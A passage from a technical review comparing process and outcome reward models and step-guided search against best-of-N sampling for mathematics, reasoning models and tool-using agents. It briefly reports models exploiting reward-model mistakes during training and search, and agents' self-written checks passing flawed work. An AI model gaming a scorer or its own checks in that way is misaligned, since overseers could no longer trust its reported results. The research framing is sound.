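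*PRO-Step* (2026) found the same pattern in questions that a model answers by looking up documents. A mathematics PRM and a PRM trained on many subjects both got worse as the number of solutions grew to 128, and often did worse than majority voting. These two PRMs checked whether the reasoning was coherent but not whether the documents supported it, so they gave high scores to plausible but made-up claims. A PRM built for this task improved with more solutions when its scores were used to weight a vote.

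PRMs can work outside mathematics when their labels suit the task. The PRM in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) learned from step labels that a program can verify, and on logic problems it beat majority voting among eight solutions on average. The conditional reward model beat an ordinary PRM in most of its tests on five MMLU-Pro subjects. But neither these experiments nor the one with documents included an ORM, so the results of Lee and colleagues remain the best evidence on how PRMs and ORMs compare outside mathematics.

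The choice can also depend on the token budget. Zhao and colleagues counted the tokens in both the solutions and the critiques on problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition. With a small budget, using all the tokens to generate more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better, and the generative PRM was worth using only when the budget was large.

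## Does step-guided search beat sampling whole solutions at equal compute?

Step-guided search tends to beat best-of-N when the budget is small, the problem is hard for the model, and the scorer suits the model's way of writing. With large budgets or strong models, best-of-N has usually done as well or better. Several published comparisons would look different if compute were counted another way.

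### What should the budget include?

Suppose a model's solutions have ten steps of 50 tokens each. At each step, a step-guided search writes eight candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The table compares this search with a single attempt and with best-of-8. The accuracies are invented, and the times assume that writing a step and scoring a batch each take one second.

| | One attempt | Best-of-8 | Step-guided search |
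|---|---|---|---|
| Finished solutions | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Tokens generated | 500 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Tokens discarded | 0 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Scores needed | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| Waiting time | 10 s | 11 s | 20 s |
| Accuracy | 40% | 65% | 60% |

Step-guided search scores 20 points higher than a single attempt, which is the fair comparison if the budget is the number of finished solutions. If the budget is the number of tokens generated, the fair comparison is best-of-8, and the search scores 5 points lower.

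The compute used for scoring can matter even more. Eighty scores take little compute if the scorer is a small model that outputs a number. But if the scorer writes a 500-token critique each time, the search uses 4,000 tokens on steps and 40,000 on critiques. With the same 44,000 tokens, best-of-N could write and score 44 whole solutions.

Even at equal compute, step-guided search can take longer than best-of-8, because it has to pause for scores after every step, while best-of-8 can generate all its solutions in parallel. This delay matters more to someone waiting for a reply than to someone who pays by the token.

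### An early lead that shrinks

Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N on 500 MATH problems, using Google's PaLM 2-S* model and budgets of up to 256 generations. They counted a beam search with N candidates per step as N generations, so both methods generated roughly the same number of tokens at each budget. Because both used the same PRM, the comparison tests whether scoring partial solutions during the search helps.

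They first trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, but even best-of-N could easily exploit its mistakes. They suspect that the labelled solutions, which came from GPT-4, were too different from PaLM's. For their experiments, they instead trained a PRM on rollouts from their own model.

With small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at high budgets it was often less accurate. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. When it generates three extra steps per candidate, a budget of 64 generations covers only 16 candidates.

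These averages combine easy and hard problems, but the results differ by difficulty. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-N didn't. On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

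Search went wrong by finding flawed solutions that the PRM scored highly. A few had only one or two steps, and others ended in repetitive steps that added nothing. On an easy problem, most of the model's attempts are right anyway, so searching for a higher score gains little and may select for these flaws. On a harder problem, the model rarely finds the answer unaided, so even imperfect guidance is useful.

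Snell and colleagues then chose the best method for each difficulty level. With 16 generations, this did nearly as well as best-of-N with 64. But this comparison didn't count the 2,048 attempts per problem that they used to estimate difficulty. That is eight times their largest search budget, so the approach saves compute only if estimating difficulty can be done with much less.

### Which model and which scorer?

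Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, using seven PRMs and Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They also tested diverse verifier tree search, a variant of beam search from Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute*. An ordinary beam search with 16 candidates keeps the best four, which may all descend from the same first step. The diverse version splits the budget into four separate searches that each keep one candidate, so the final solutions come from four separate beginnings.

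The choice of process reward model (PRM) could determine which method performed better. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500, search improved a lot with larger budgets when the PRM came from the Skywork or Qwen2.5-Math series. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, which were trained on other models' solutions, search did worse than majority voting, and best-of-N usually worked better than search. A poorly matched PRM affects every step of beam search but only the final choice in best-of-N. PRMs that were better at finding mistakes also gave better results overall.

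Small models gained more from search than large ones. With fewer than 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones. With 7 to 32 billion, the diverse search did well on easy and medium problems, and beam search was better on hard ones. With 72 billion parameters, best-of-N was best at every difficulty level.

Liu and colleagues called a problem easy if the model solved it in at least half of its attempts, and hard if it solved it in less than a tenth. They preferred these fixed limits to dividing the problems into five equal groups because almost all problems are easy for a strong model. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model solves 76% of the MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time, so most of the five groups would contain only easy problems.

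With the same model and number of generations, search guided by one RLHFlow PRM generated nearly twice as many tokens as search guided by the other, so their compute budgets were not equal. The first PRM was trained on longer solutions, averaging 333 tokens rather than 237, and seems to have favoured longer steps. Accuracy also depended on the rule for choosing the final answer. With one Skywork PRM, it ranged from 83.0% to 87.0% on MATH-500, and a plain majority vote got 86.8%.

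The paper's title compares a small model that searches with a large one that answers once. On MATH-500, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model got 72.2% with a budget of 512, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama got 71.4%. On the 2024 AIME, the small model got only 10.0%, compared with 23.3% for the large one. A 3-billion-parameter model beat the large one on both tests, though by only two of 30 problems on the AIME. These results show how much search can help a small model, but not whether the search should score steps, because the large model didn't search at all.

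*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) also found no method that was best in every case. The study used more than 30 billion tokens generated by eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters.

### Losing every good prefix

Beam search fails if it discards every prefix that could have led to a right answer. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and gave each a value model trained on final answers and a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels. Their search generated eight candidates for every prefix it kept. They compared it with repeated sampling on coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right.

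The table shows the search's lead in coverage, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. Negative numbers mean that repeated sampling was ahead.

| Problem level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
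| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The value model's deficit was larger when its training excluded the level being tested. With 32 solutions, the deficit grew from 19.3 to 25.8 points on level 4 and from 23.9 to 32.8 points on level 5.

Yu and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions, although the search generated about eight times as much text. In the "1 solution" columns, the search's leads come from comparing eight candidates at every step with a single attempt. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the value-model search at four solutions each. With equal tokens, repeated sampling would have had about eight solutions for each one from the search, so it would probably have been ahead from the start. With 32 solutions each, the search scored lower even though it had generated about as much text as 256 full attempts.

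Coverage assumes a perfect verifier at the end, so it's the right measure for proofs and for programs with good tests. When an imperfect scorer has to choose the answer, it may miss the one right solution among 32. This difference probably explains why Yu and colleagues saw some of the largest losses on hard problems, while Snell and colleagues, who measured accuracy after the PRM had chosen an answer, saw gains on fairly hard ones.

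To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches in which the value model kept 8 of 64 candidates at every step. They ran rollouts from each candidate, 4 on GSM8K and 16 on MATH, and called it viable if at least one rollout reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search had viable candidates at some step and kept none of them. In the rest, the language model had generated no viable candidate at some step. The value model was most likely to drop all the viable candidates when there were few.

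Scoring errors may not explain all of these losses. As with rollout labels, a prefix with almost no chance of success can pass the test by luck, and even an exact scorer would rank it low.

But another experiment gives stronger evidence against the scorer. Instead of keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates, Yu and colleagues drew candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. At the most random setting, a score of 1 gave a candidate only about 1.1 times the odds of a score of 0. This nearly uniform draw kept a viable prefix more often than the top-eight rule did, by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points on each of the levels missing from training. The highest-scoring candidates may often have been versions of the same wrong idea, which would make keeping eight of them little better than keeping one. These results don't justify ignoring the scores, because the experiment tested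 single pruning decisions rather than whole searches, and a nearly uniform draw also keeps many bad prefixes.

The same value model kept a viable candidate more often when it scored one completed solution per candidate instead of the prefix. The gain was 1.7 points on MATH and 6.0 points on the unfamiliar level 4. The model apparently scored finished solutions more accurately than partial ones.

### Best-of-8 against tree search

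In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the matching Qwen PRM on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy averaged over the sets and the total number of tokens the model wrote, including discarded tokens.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
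| Best-of-8, by the last step's score | 72.7% | 82 |
| Keep the best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Keep the best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search that keeps 4 prefixes | 71.9% | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

Beam search and MCTS weren't significantly less accurate than best-of-8, but beam search used about 2.5 times as many tokens and MCTS about 11 times as many. Counting only the text of the solutions each method ended with would make beam search appear to use fewer tokens than best-of-8 (9 million against 82 million).

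Best-first search always extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree. The search finished a solution only 53% of the time, probably because short prefixes contain few steps that could be wrong and so tend to score well. It keeps returning to these short prefixes instead of completing a longer one.

Some results are more favorable to step-guided search. The version with six candidates per step used fewer tokens than best-of-8 and was only 1.1 points less accurate. A fair comparison would be with best-of-5 or best-of-6, which Cinquin and colleagues didn't test. The MCTS average is low because of a single set, on which MCTS got 31.7% and best-of-8 got 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS averages 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%.

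Search may have helped on the hardest problems. Of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, best-of-8 solved 9, beam search 14 and MCTS 15. Even a perfect choice among the eight samples would have solved only 13, so the searches must have found some correct answers that the samples didn't contain. Sixty problems are too few to be conclusive, but the results are consistent with Snell and colleagues' finding that search helps when the model rarely succeeds unaided.

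Cinquin and colleagues blame the PRM's scores for early steps. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This decline alone doesn't show that the early scores are bad, because even exact values become less informative further from the end. A prefix with a true 0.6 chance of success still fails 40% of the time. The PRM also came from the team that argued for judging correctness instead of forecasting success, so its scores may not have measured the chance of success, which the search needed.

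The ranking of the tree searches is better evidence of a problem with the PRM's scores for partial solutions. MCTS, which scores only finished solutions, had the best average rank, and the methods that relied most on the partial-solution scores did worse.

### When more candidates don't help

Raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 per step more than tripled the tokens and didn't improve accuracy. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* offers a mathematical reason. Suppose that one of n candidate steps is right, that its true quality is higher than that of the others by Δ, and that every score has a random error with standard deviation σ. By luck alone, the highest score among the n − 1 wrong steps will exceed their true quality by about

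σ × √(2 ln(n − 1)).

When this bonus is larger than Δ, the best-looking wrong step will usually look better than the right one. That happens once n exceeds

1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

A modest improvement in the scorer makes a much wider search worthwhile. The limit is between two and three candidates when Δ equals σ, 16 when Δ is 2.33 times σ, and 91 when Δ is three times σ.

The paper's model doesn't imply that search starts to do harm at this limit, though the paper treats the limit that way. With Δ equal to σ and 16 candidates, the right step gets the highest score about 26% of the time, while a step chosen at random would be right 6% of the time. If errors are random and right steps score higher on average, choosing by score can't be worse than choosing at random. When search lowers accuracy, as it did in the paper for two models scored by perplexity, the errors must be systematic. The scorer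 must give higher scores to some kind of wrong step, as with the short and repetitive solutions that Snell and colleagues found.

### Letting weaker prefixes survive

One response to these failures is to keep the candidates more varied, as the diverse search from Hugging Face does by separating its beginnings. Another is to let chance decide which prefixes survive. *Rollout Roulette* (2025) does this with particle filtering, a statistical method that represents many possibilities by a population of samples, called particles. Here each particle is a prefix, and the search repeats three operations:

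1. The model adds one step to each of the N prefixes.
2. The PRM scores the results.
3. The program draws N prefixes from them with replacement, with odds in proportion to weights based on the scores, so it may copy a good prefix several times and drop a poor one.

Suppose four prefixes have weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. On average, the next population contains 1.8 copies of the first, 1.2 of the second, 0.6 of the third and 0.4 of the fourth. A beam search that keeps two would always drop the last two. In the particle filter, the weakest prefix has a 34% chance of surviving. If it survives and the PRM had underrated it, later scores can correct the mistake.

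Yu and colleagues' results support this idea, since random draws kept viable prefixes more often than strict ranking did. But particle filtering can't erase steps as VGB can, so it can't recover a prefix once it drops the last copy.

A third response is to train better PRMs. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this matters more than the choice of search procedure, at least for small models, because search was worthwhile with a good PRM but worse than voting with a poor one.

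### Short deadlines and long ones

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, compared best-of-N, beam search, MCTS and majority voting by hours of running time and number of generations. Best-of-N did best when time was short because it is simple and fast, while MCTS was the most accurate when compute was plentiful. Cinquin and colleagues, however, found no clear advantage for MCTS even when it used 11 times as many tokens as best-of-8, so the benefit of a long search probably depends on the model and the PRM.

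Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on mathematics. They also tested whether a PRM trained on mathematics can judge programs, but only with best-of-8. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a coding model with 7 billion parameters scored 14.2% with one attempt, 15.6% with a majority vote, 18.7% with a PRM trained on code, and 22.6% with one trained on mathematics. On MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises, the code PRM did slightly better than the mathematics PRM, with 78.6% against 77.3%. With QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, neither PRM improved on a single attempt on BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark.

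These gains look smaller once the scorer's computation is counted. Chen and colleagues built both PRMs from a 72-billion-parameter model, about ten times the size of the smaller coding model. The computation needed to process a token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so scoring eight programs takes about as much arithmetic as writing 80 more with the smaller model. The difference in waiting time is smaller because a model can process many tokens at once when it reads, which makes reading faster than writing. Without tests to run, though, one would still need a way to choose among the 80 extra programs.

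### Judging a step by what comes after it

One of the best results for step-guided search also blurs the distinction between step scores and outcome scores. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested several PRMs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six sets of mathematics problems. The PRMs chose either among eight finished solutions or among eight candidates at every step. All six older PRMs tested in both ways did worse when guiding steps. For example, the Qwen PRM that Cinquin and colleagues used fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and one trained on PRM800K fell from 47.7% to 43.8%.

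Their own scorer, GPRM, has 4 billion parameters and did much better when guiding steps. It reads the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the step in question and *the rest of the solution*. It then writes an analysis and a verdict on that one step. During a search, the rest of the solution doesn't exist yet, so the model has to write it first:

1. The model continues the current prefix to a final answer eight times.
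2. GPRM judges the next step in each of the eight continuations, in the light of what follows it.
3. The program keeps one step that GPRM judged correct, discards everything after it, and starts again from the longer prefix.

The table compares GPRM with a version that isn't given the rest of the solution. Token counts are per problem and include input and output.

| | Accuracy | Tokens | Waiting time |
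|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, later steps hidden | 47.8% | 140,442 | 15.5 s |
| Step-guided, later steps hidden | 48.6% | 152,327 | 17.7 s |
| Best-of-8, later steps visible | 50.0% | 162,755 | 18.7 s |
| Step-guided, later steps visible | 55.0% | 261,532 | 25.2 s |

Guiding the search added 5.0 points when GPRM was given the later steps, but only 0.8 when it wasn't. Most of the gain therefore depended on completing each candidate before judging it, which also helped the value model of Yu and colleagues. GPRM judges a single step, but its judgment, like an outcome score, draws on a finished solution and a final answer.

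Step-guided search scored 5 points higher than best-of-8 but used 61% more tokens, which would be enough to sample about 13 whole solutions instead of 8. Going from one attempt to best-of-8 raised accuracy from 41.0% to 50.0%, or about 3 points per doubling of the number of samples. At that rate, best-of-13 would reach about 52%, so step-guided search would probably still lead by about 3 points at equal compute.

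The lead is uneven, however. In the detailed results for the final version of GPRM, accuracy on 40 AMC problems rose from 63.0% to 85.0%, which accounts for almost three quarters of the average gain. Accuracy on MATH fell from 82.6% to 80.0%.

Scoring also takes up nearly all of the counted tokens. GPRM used 17,555 tokens to check one existing solution without the later-step view, and eight times that is almost exactly the 140,442 tokens in the first row. A majority vote of eight solutions needs no scoring and got 48.0%. If a solution takes about 1,000 tokens, the step-guided search used enough tokens to generate roughly 260 solutions for a vote, but the paper includes no test of a vote that large.

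A further comparison would show whether the step verdicts themselves help. The step-guided search produces eight finished solutions in its first round, as many as best-of-8, and about 80 in all for a ten-step solution, but it discards nearly all of them. A program could instead keep all 80 and return the one that GPRM rated highest. If the step-guided search still did better, its lead would have to come from its choice of steps.

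## Do reasoning models and tool-using agents still gain from step scores?

Reasoning models have gained little from external step scores so far, because they do much of their searching inside one long solution and can often recover from a wrong step. Agents have more to gain, since some actions can't be undone. In a November 2026 test, judging every action before running it raised success rates by 3 to 8 percentage points. But a stronger model did the judging, and the agents used several times as many tokens.

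### Search inside one long trace

Most of the models in the equal-compute comparisons wrote short solutions and rarely revisited earlier steps. A reasoning model writes a long trace in which it checks its work, abandons some approaches and tries others before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how this behaviour can arise in a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that they rewarded only for a correct final answer and the required format, without prescribing any intermediate steps.

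As training went on, the traces grew longer and began to include checks and alternative approaches. In one trace, the model squares both sides of an equation twice, gets a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A trace like this is a search in which the model itself controls when to abandon a line of work. Searching across traces with a majority vote, which requires no step scores, still raised accuracy to 86.7%.

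Step scores are less useful when a model can recover from its mistakes. Suppose two models both have an 80% chance of success from a good prefix. After a mistake, the first model never notices and succeeds only 5% of the time. The second notices four times out of five and then has an 80% chance again, so it succeeds 64% of the time. Replacing the bad prefix with the good one raises the success rate by 75 percentage points for the first model and 16 for the second. The smaller difference also takes far more rollouts to measure. For the difference to be three times its standard error, the second model needs about 140 rollouts from each prefix, compared with about 4 for the first, and each rollout of a reasoning model can run to thousands of tokens.

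Scoring steps for correctness can penalize a good trace, because it may contain a wrong approach that the model later drops. PRMs already tend to reject short solutions that recover from a mistake.

One alternative is to score a partial trace by its pattern of revisions, without judging whether any particular step is correct. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) marked the places where Qwen3-8B revised its work in 6,000 traces on AIME problems. Early, isolated corrections were often compatible with a right answer, while wrong traces more often contained serious revisions that continued and clustered late. A program can detect this pattern before the trace ends. Using it to stop unpromising traces worked better than a fixed length limit at early and intermediate points, but a moderate length limit was still competitive for finished traces.

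Training can also change where a model revises. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), reinforcement learning barely changed the average trace length, from 7,148 tokens to 7,136, but the model backtracked more in its correct attempts and less in its wrong ones. The paper interprets this as more productive self-correction. Some of the shift could also come from the trained model solving harder problems, which need longer traces.

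Some models reason without writing text, so an ordinary PRM has no written steps to score. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked the leading answer inside such a model as it worked on multiple-choice questions. In 32% of cases, the model settled on one answer and later switched to another, and 52% of these switches were to the right answer.

### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs and tree search

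The DeepSeek team listed both methods among its unsuccessful attempts when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It gave three reasons for dropping PRMs. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit the PRM's mistakes, so the team would have had to keep retraining the PRM.

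For tree search, the team had the model divide its answers into parts and used a trained value model to guide MCTS. It planned to train both models on the answers that the search found, then repeat the process. But text allows far more continuations than a chess position allows moves. The team limited the number of branches, which could trap the search among poor solutions. It also struggled to train a value model good enough to keep improving the results.

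These reasons mainly concern training. A reward used only in search, as Wei and colleagues explain, leaves the model as it was.

The DeepSeek team accepted that PRMs can help rank finished answers or guide a search, and that MCTS with a trained value model can improve answers at test time. It also warned that its failures with these methods don't show that they can't work. DeepSeek-R1 is strong evidence that a model can learn to reason well without step labels, but it provides little evidence about whether step scores would help such a model search.

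### Can a model learn to judge steps from final answers?

If training on final answers also teaches a model to recognise bad steps, a separate PRM may be unnecessary. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. QwQ-32B scored 83.7 out of 100 and DeepSeek-R1 83.5. The best of the trained PRMs, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3, and an ordinary Qwen2.5 model the same size as QwQ scored 49.3.

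This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards. DeepSeek-R1, unlike R1-Zero, was also trained on worked examples and with rewards based on human preferences. The reasoning models could also generate long reasoning before giving a verdict, while the PRMs output their scores directly. Written reasoning alone had raised GenPRM's score on the same benchmark by 15 points.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence. Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics problems and tested it during training. Its ability to judge steps improved along with its accuracy, and often before it. Some of the early improvement may have come from learning to follow the test's instructions, which base models do poorly.

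The models judged solutions more accurately when they could solve the problem themselves. According to the paper's counts, DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly on problems it could solve and 69% on problems it couldn't. For the ordinary Qwen model, the figures were 73% and 31%. This doesn't prove that one skill causes the other, because solutions to hard problems may also be harder to judge. Either way, a model's judgement is weakest on the problems it usually fails, where a search most needs guidance.

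Feng and colleagues then had QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 choose among their own solutions to 78 competition problems. The table shows how many problems were solved with 64 solutions per problem, converted from the paper's percentages.

| How the program chose | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64 | 64 |
| PRM with 72 billion parameters | 64 | 64 |
| The model's own judgement | 66 | 66 |
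| Perfect choice | 73 | 72 |

The PRM added nothing to a majority vote. Using the models' own judgement raised the number of problems solved by two, a difference too small to be conclusive. Judging every solution also took extra compute, although sampling more solutions for the vote might not have helped either, since going from 32 to 64 had made no difference.

On one hard problem, QwQ approved 55 of its 64 solutions, but only 2 of those (3.6%) were right. A random choice would have done slightly better, since 4.7% of all 64 were right. DeepSeek-R1 approved 39 solutions to the same problem, of which 10 (26%) were right. That was also slightly worse than chance, since 30% of all its solutions were right, but Feng and colleagues take its higher precision as a sign of better judgement than QwQ's. QwQ did better on another problem, where it approved 13 solutions, including both of the right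 ones.

### Do long traces need any verification?

A model can also learn to write long traces by imitation, without any reward. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using n training examples. One learner copies n correct traces from an expert. The other trains a verifier on n traces from its own starting model, each with a reward.

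The reward is 0 at every token until the trace reaches a correct solution and 1 at every token after that, so the total is higher when the model finds the solution sooner. With a budget of H = 1,000 tokens, a trace that reaches one after 300 tokens gets a total reward of about 700, and a trace that never reaches one gets 0.

With n examples and a budget of H, the copying learner's average reward falls short of the expert's by at least about H/√n in the worst case. The learner with a verifier falls short of the best expert by at most about H/n. If n = H, the first bound grows as √H and the second stays constant. For H = 10,000, ignoring constants, the bounds are 100 and 1.

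The result requires two conditions. First, the starting model's traces must vary a lot in how quickly they reach an answer. This variation makes them hard to imitate because the learner can't distinguish which differences matter. Second, the starting model must have a reasonable chance of producing a trace clearly better than its average, so that a verifier has good traces to select.

The growing gap in accuracy comes from the experiments; the theorem doesn't imply it. The maximum reward is H, so a gap of √H becomes a smaller share of it as the budget increases. On MATH, Setlur and colleagues trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to imitate sequences of wrong attempts followed by a right one. Best-of-N with an outcome verifier matched these models' accuracy with about an eighth of the test-time compute. At equal compute, it also beat s1, a model trained to imitate traces from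 one of Google's reasoning models. But on the problems with the least varied traces, imitation was about two points ahead.

Imitation can still work well when the expert is much stronger. The DeepSeek team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on traces from DeepSeek-R1, and it solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems. A model of the same size that the team trained with reinforcement learning solved 47.0%. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes an expert fairly close to the starting model. DeepSeek-R1 had also learned from outcome rewards itself.

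The theorem supports verification, but not step scores in particular. Checking whether and when the trace reached the right answer is enough, whether in training or during search. Setlur and colleagues leave the comparison of sparse and dense rewards to future work.

### When an action can't be undone

A program can return to any point in a written solution by copying the text up to that point. An agent changes files, databases or web pages, so going back means restoring those too. Best-of-8 needs eight copies of the environment, but as Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, an agent working on someone's own computer has only one.

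Suppose an agent takes 20 actions to finish a task, and each has a 2% chance of doing permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The agent would avoid damage 67% of the time. A check that catches four out of five harmful actions before they run would raise that to about 92%, while a score for the finished attempt would come too late to prevent any damage.

An agent can check an action by predicting its result before taking it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a language model simulates each action and the agent goes ahead only if the predicted result is good. This improved success on web tasks and prevented catastrophic actions.

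An agent's finished attempt should be easier to give an outcome score than a purely written solution, because its record contains error messages and test results (*Blind Spots*, 2026). But *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) warns that when an agent writes its own check, the work may pass because the check missed an error rather than because the work is correct.

Step scores can also help choose among finished attempts. *SCI-PRM* (2026) adds up the scores of every step in a tool-using attempt and subtracts a fixed penalty for each step, since a plain sum would favour long attempts. Any extra step that scores above the penalty still raises the total.

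Errors in step rewards matter more when the rewards are used to choose an agent's actions at test time than when they are used to train it. *PRO-CUA* (2026), which uses step rewards to train agents that operate computers, points out that training averages over many judgements, so it can tolerate some errors. At test time, one wrong judgement can decide which action the agent takes.

### Can scorers recognise a wrong tool call?

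*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests scorers on 984 such decisions. Each case gives the scorer the task history, descriptions of the available tools, a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Some wrong actions come from a model that departed from a known good solution at a single step. Others come from complete failed attempts, after which a language model located the first mistake and proposed a correction.

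The table shows how often different scorers chose the correct action in cases drawn from four older benchmarks. Guessing would get 50%.

| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Best PRM for mathematics or web browsing | 41.5% | 64.1% | 45.0% | 60.8% | 52.8% |
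| Qwen3-4B | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on tool use | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

The PRMs for mathematics and web browsing did little better than guessing. After reinforcement learning on the task, the small Qwen model had the highest average, but its training cases came from BFCL and ToolSandbox. On the other two benchmarks it improved but still did worse than Claude, so its lead over the large models comes from BFCL.

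GPT-5 and Claude chose the wrong action more than half the time on BFCL, so they weren't just guessing. In one case that suggests a reason, a user asks an agent to copy files into another folder. The wrong action gives the copy command the files' full paths, which would work on most computers, but this tool accepts only names in the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. A scorer that relies on ordinary knowledge of computers would choose the wrong action. Mistakes in the labels could also have contributed, although people agreed with 96 of 100 labels sampled from the whole test.

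Li and colleagues also used some of the scorers in best-of-8 searches on GTA and BFCL. Scorers that did better on the test produced larger gains, while those that got less than 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without search.

### Choosing every action in a terminal

Bhandari and colleagues tested action-by-action selection on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent works by typing commands. At each turn, the agent proposes four or eight actions, and a second model, the selector, reads them all and picks the one it judges most likely to make progress. Only that action runs. The selector's choice serves the same purpose as a step score, although the selector gives no numerical scores.

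The success rates below average the results with two selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each setting had four attempts per task.

| Agent | Actions proposed per turn | Success rate | Average turns | Tokens, relative to one action per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8% | 40 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1 |
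| K2-Horizon-375B | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |

The token figures include only the text the models generated. The selector also has to read the task history at every turn, so the total computation is larger.

Selection helped the two agents in different ways. Qwen's wrong submissions fell from 44.9% of attempts to 34.6% when it proposed eight actions. K2-Horizon submitted about as many wrong solutions as before but almost stopped running out of room in its context, the text it can take into account at once. The selectors favored actions that edited files or ran tests over those that only inspected files, and both agents repeated failed commands less often. But Qwen hit the eight-hour time limit in 4.4% of attempts, up from 2.0%, because generating and comparing eight actions takes time.

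The selector doesn't have to be right at every turn. Bhandari and colleagues prove that the guided agent succeeds at least as often as the original, apart from a small discount for later rewards, if

the average of A(s, a) is at least 0,

where A is the advantage of action a in situation s under the original agent. The average covers the actions the selector picks in the situations the *guided* agent reaches, so a selector that is accurate only in the original agent's usual situations may not be good enough. An average can also hide a rare disaster. In this calculation, deleting someone's files counts the same as any other failed task, unless the reward includes the damage.

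Both selectors were stronger than the agents they guided. In public tests with a different agent program, Kimi-K3 solved about 88% of these tasks by itself. Someone who can afford to run it at every turn would probably do better to give it the whole task.

These results compare action selection against a single attempt. The tokens that Qwen and its selector used with four actions per turn would have been enough for about five complete attempts by Qwen alone, or slightly fewer with a selector to choose among them. That selector could have used the test results to choose. When the environment is easy to copy, whole attempts may be a better use of those tokens. On a user's own computer, judging each action before running it may be the only practical way to search.

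## Can repeated improvement work when only the final answer is rewarded?

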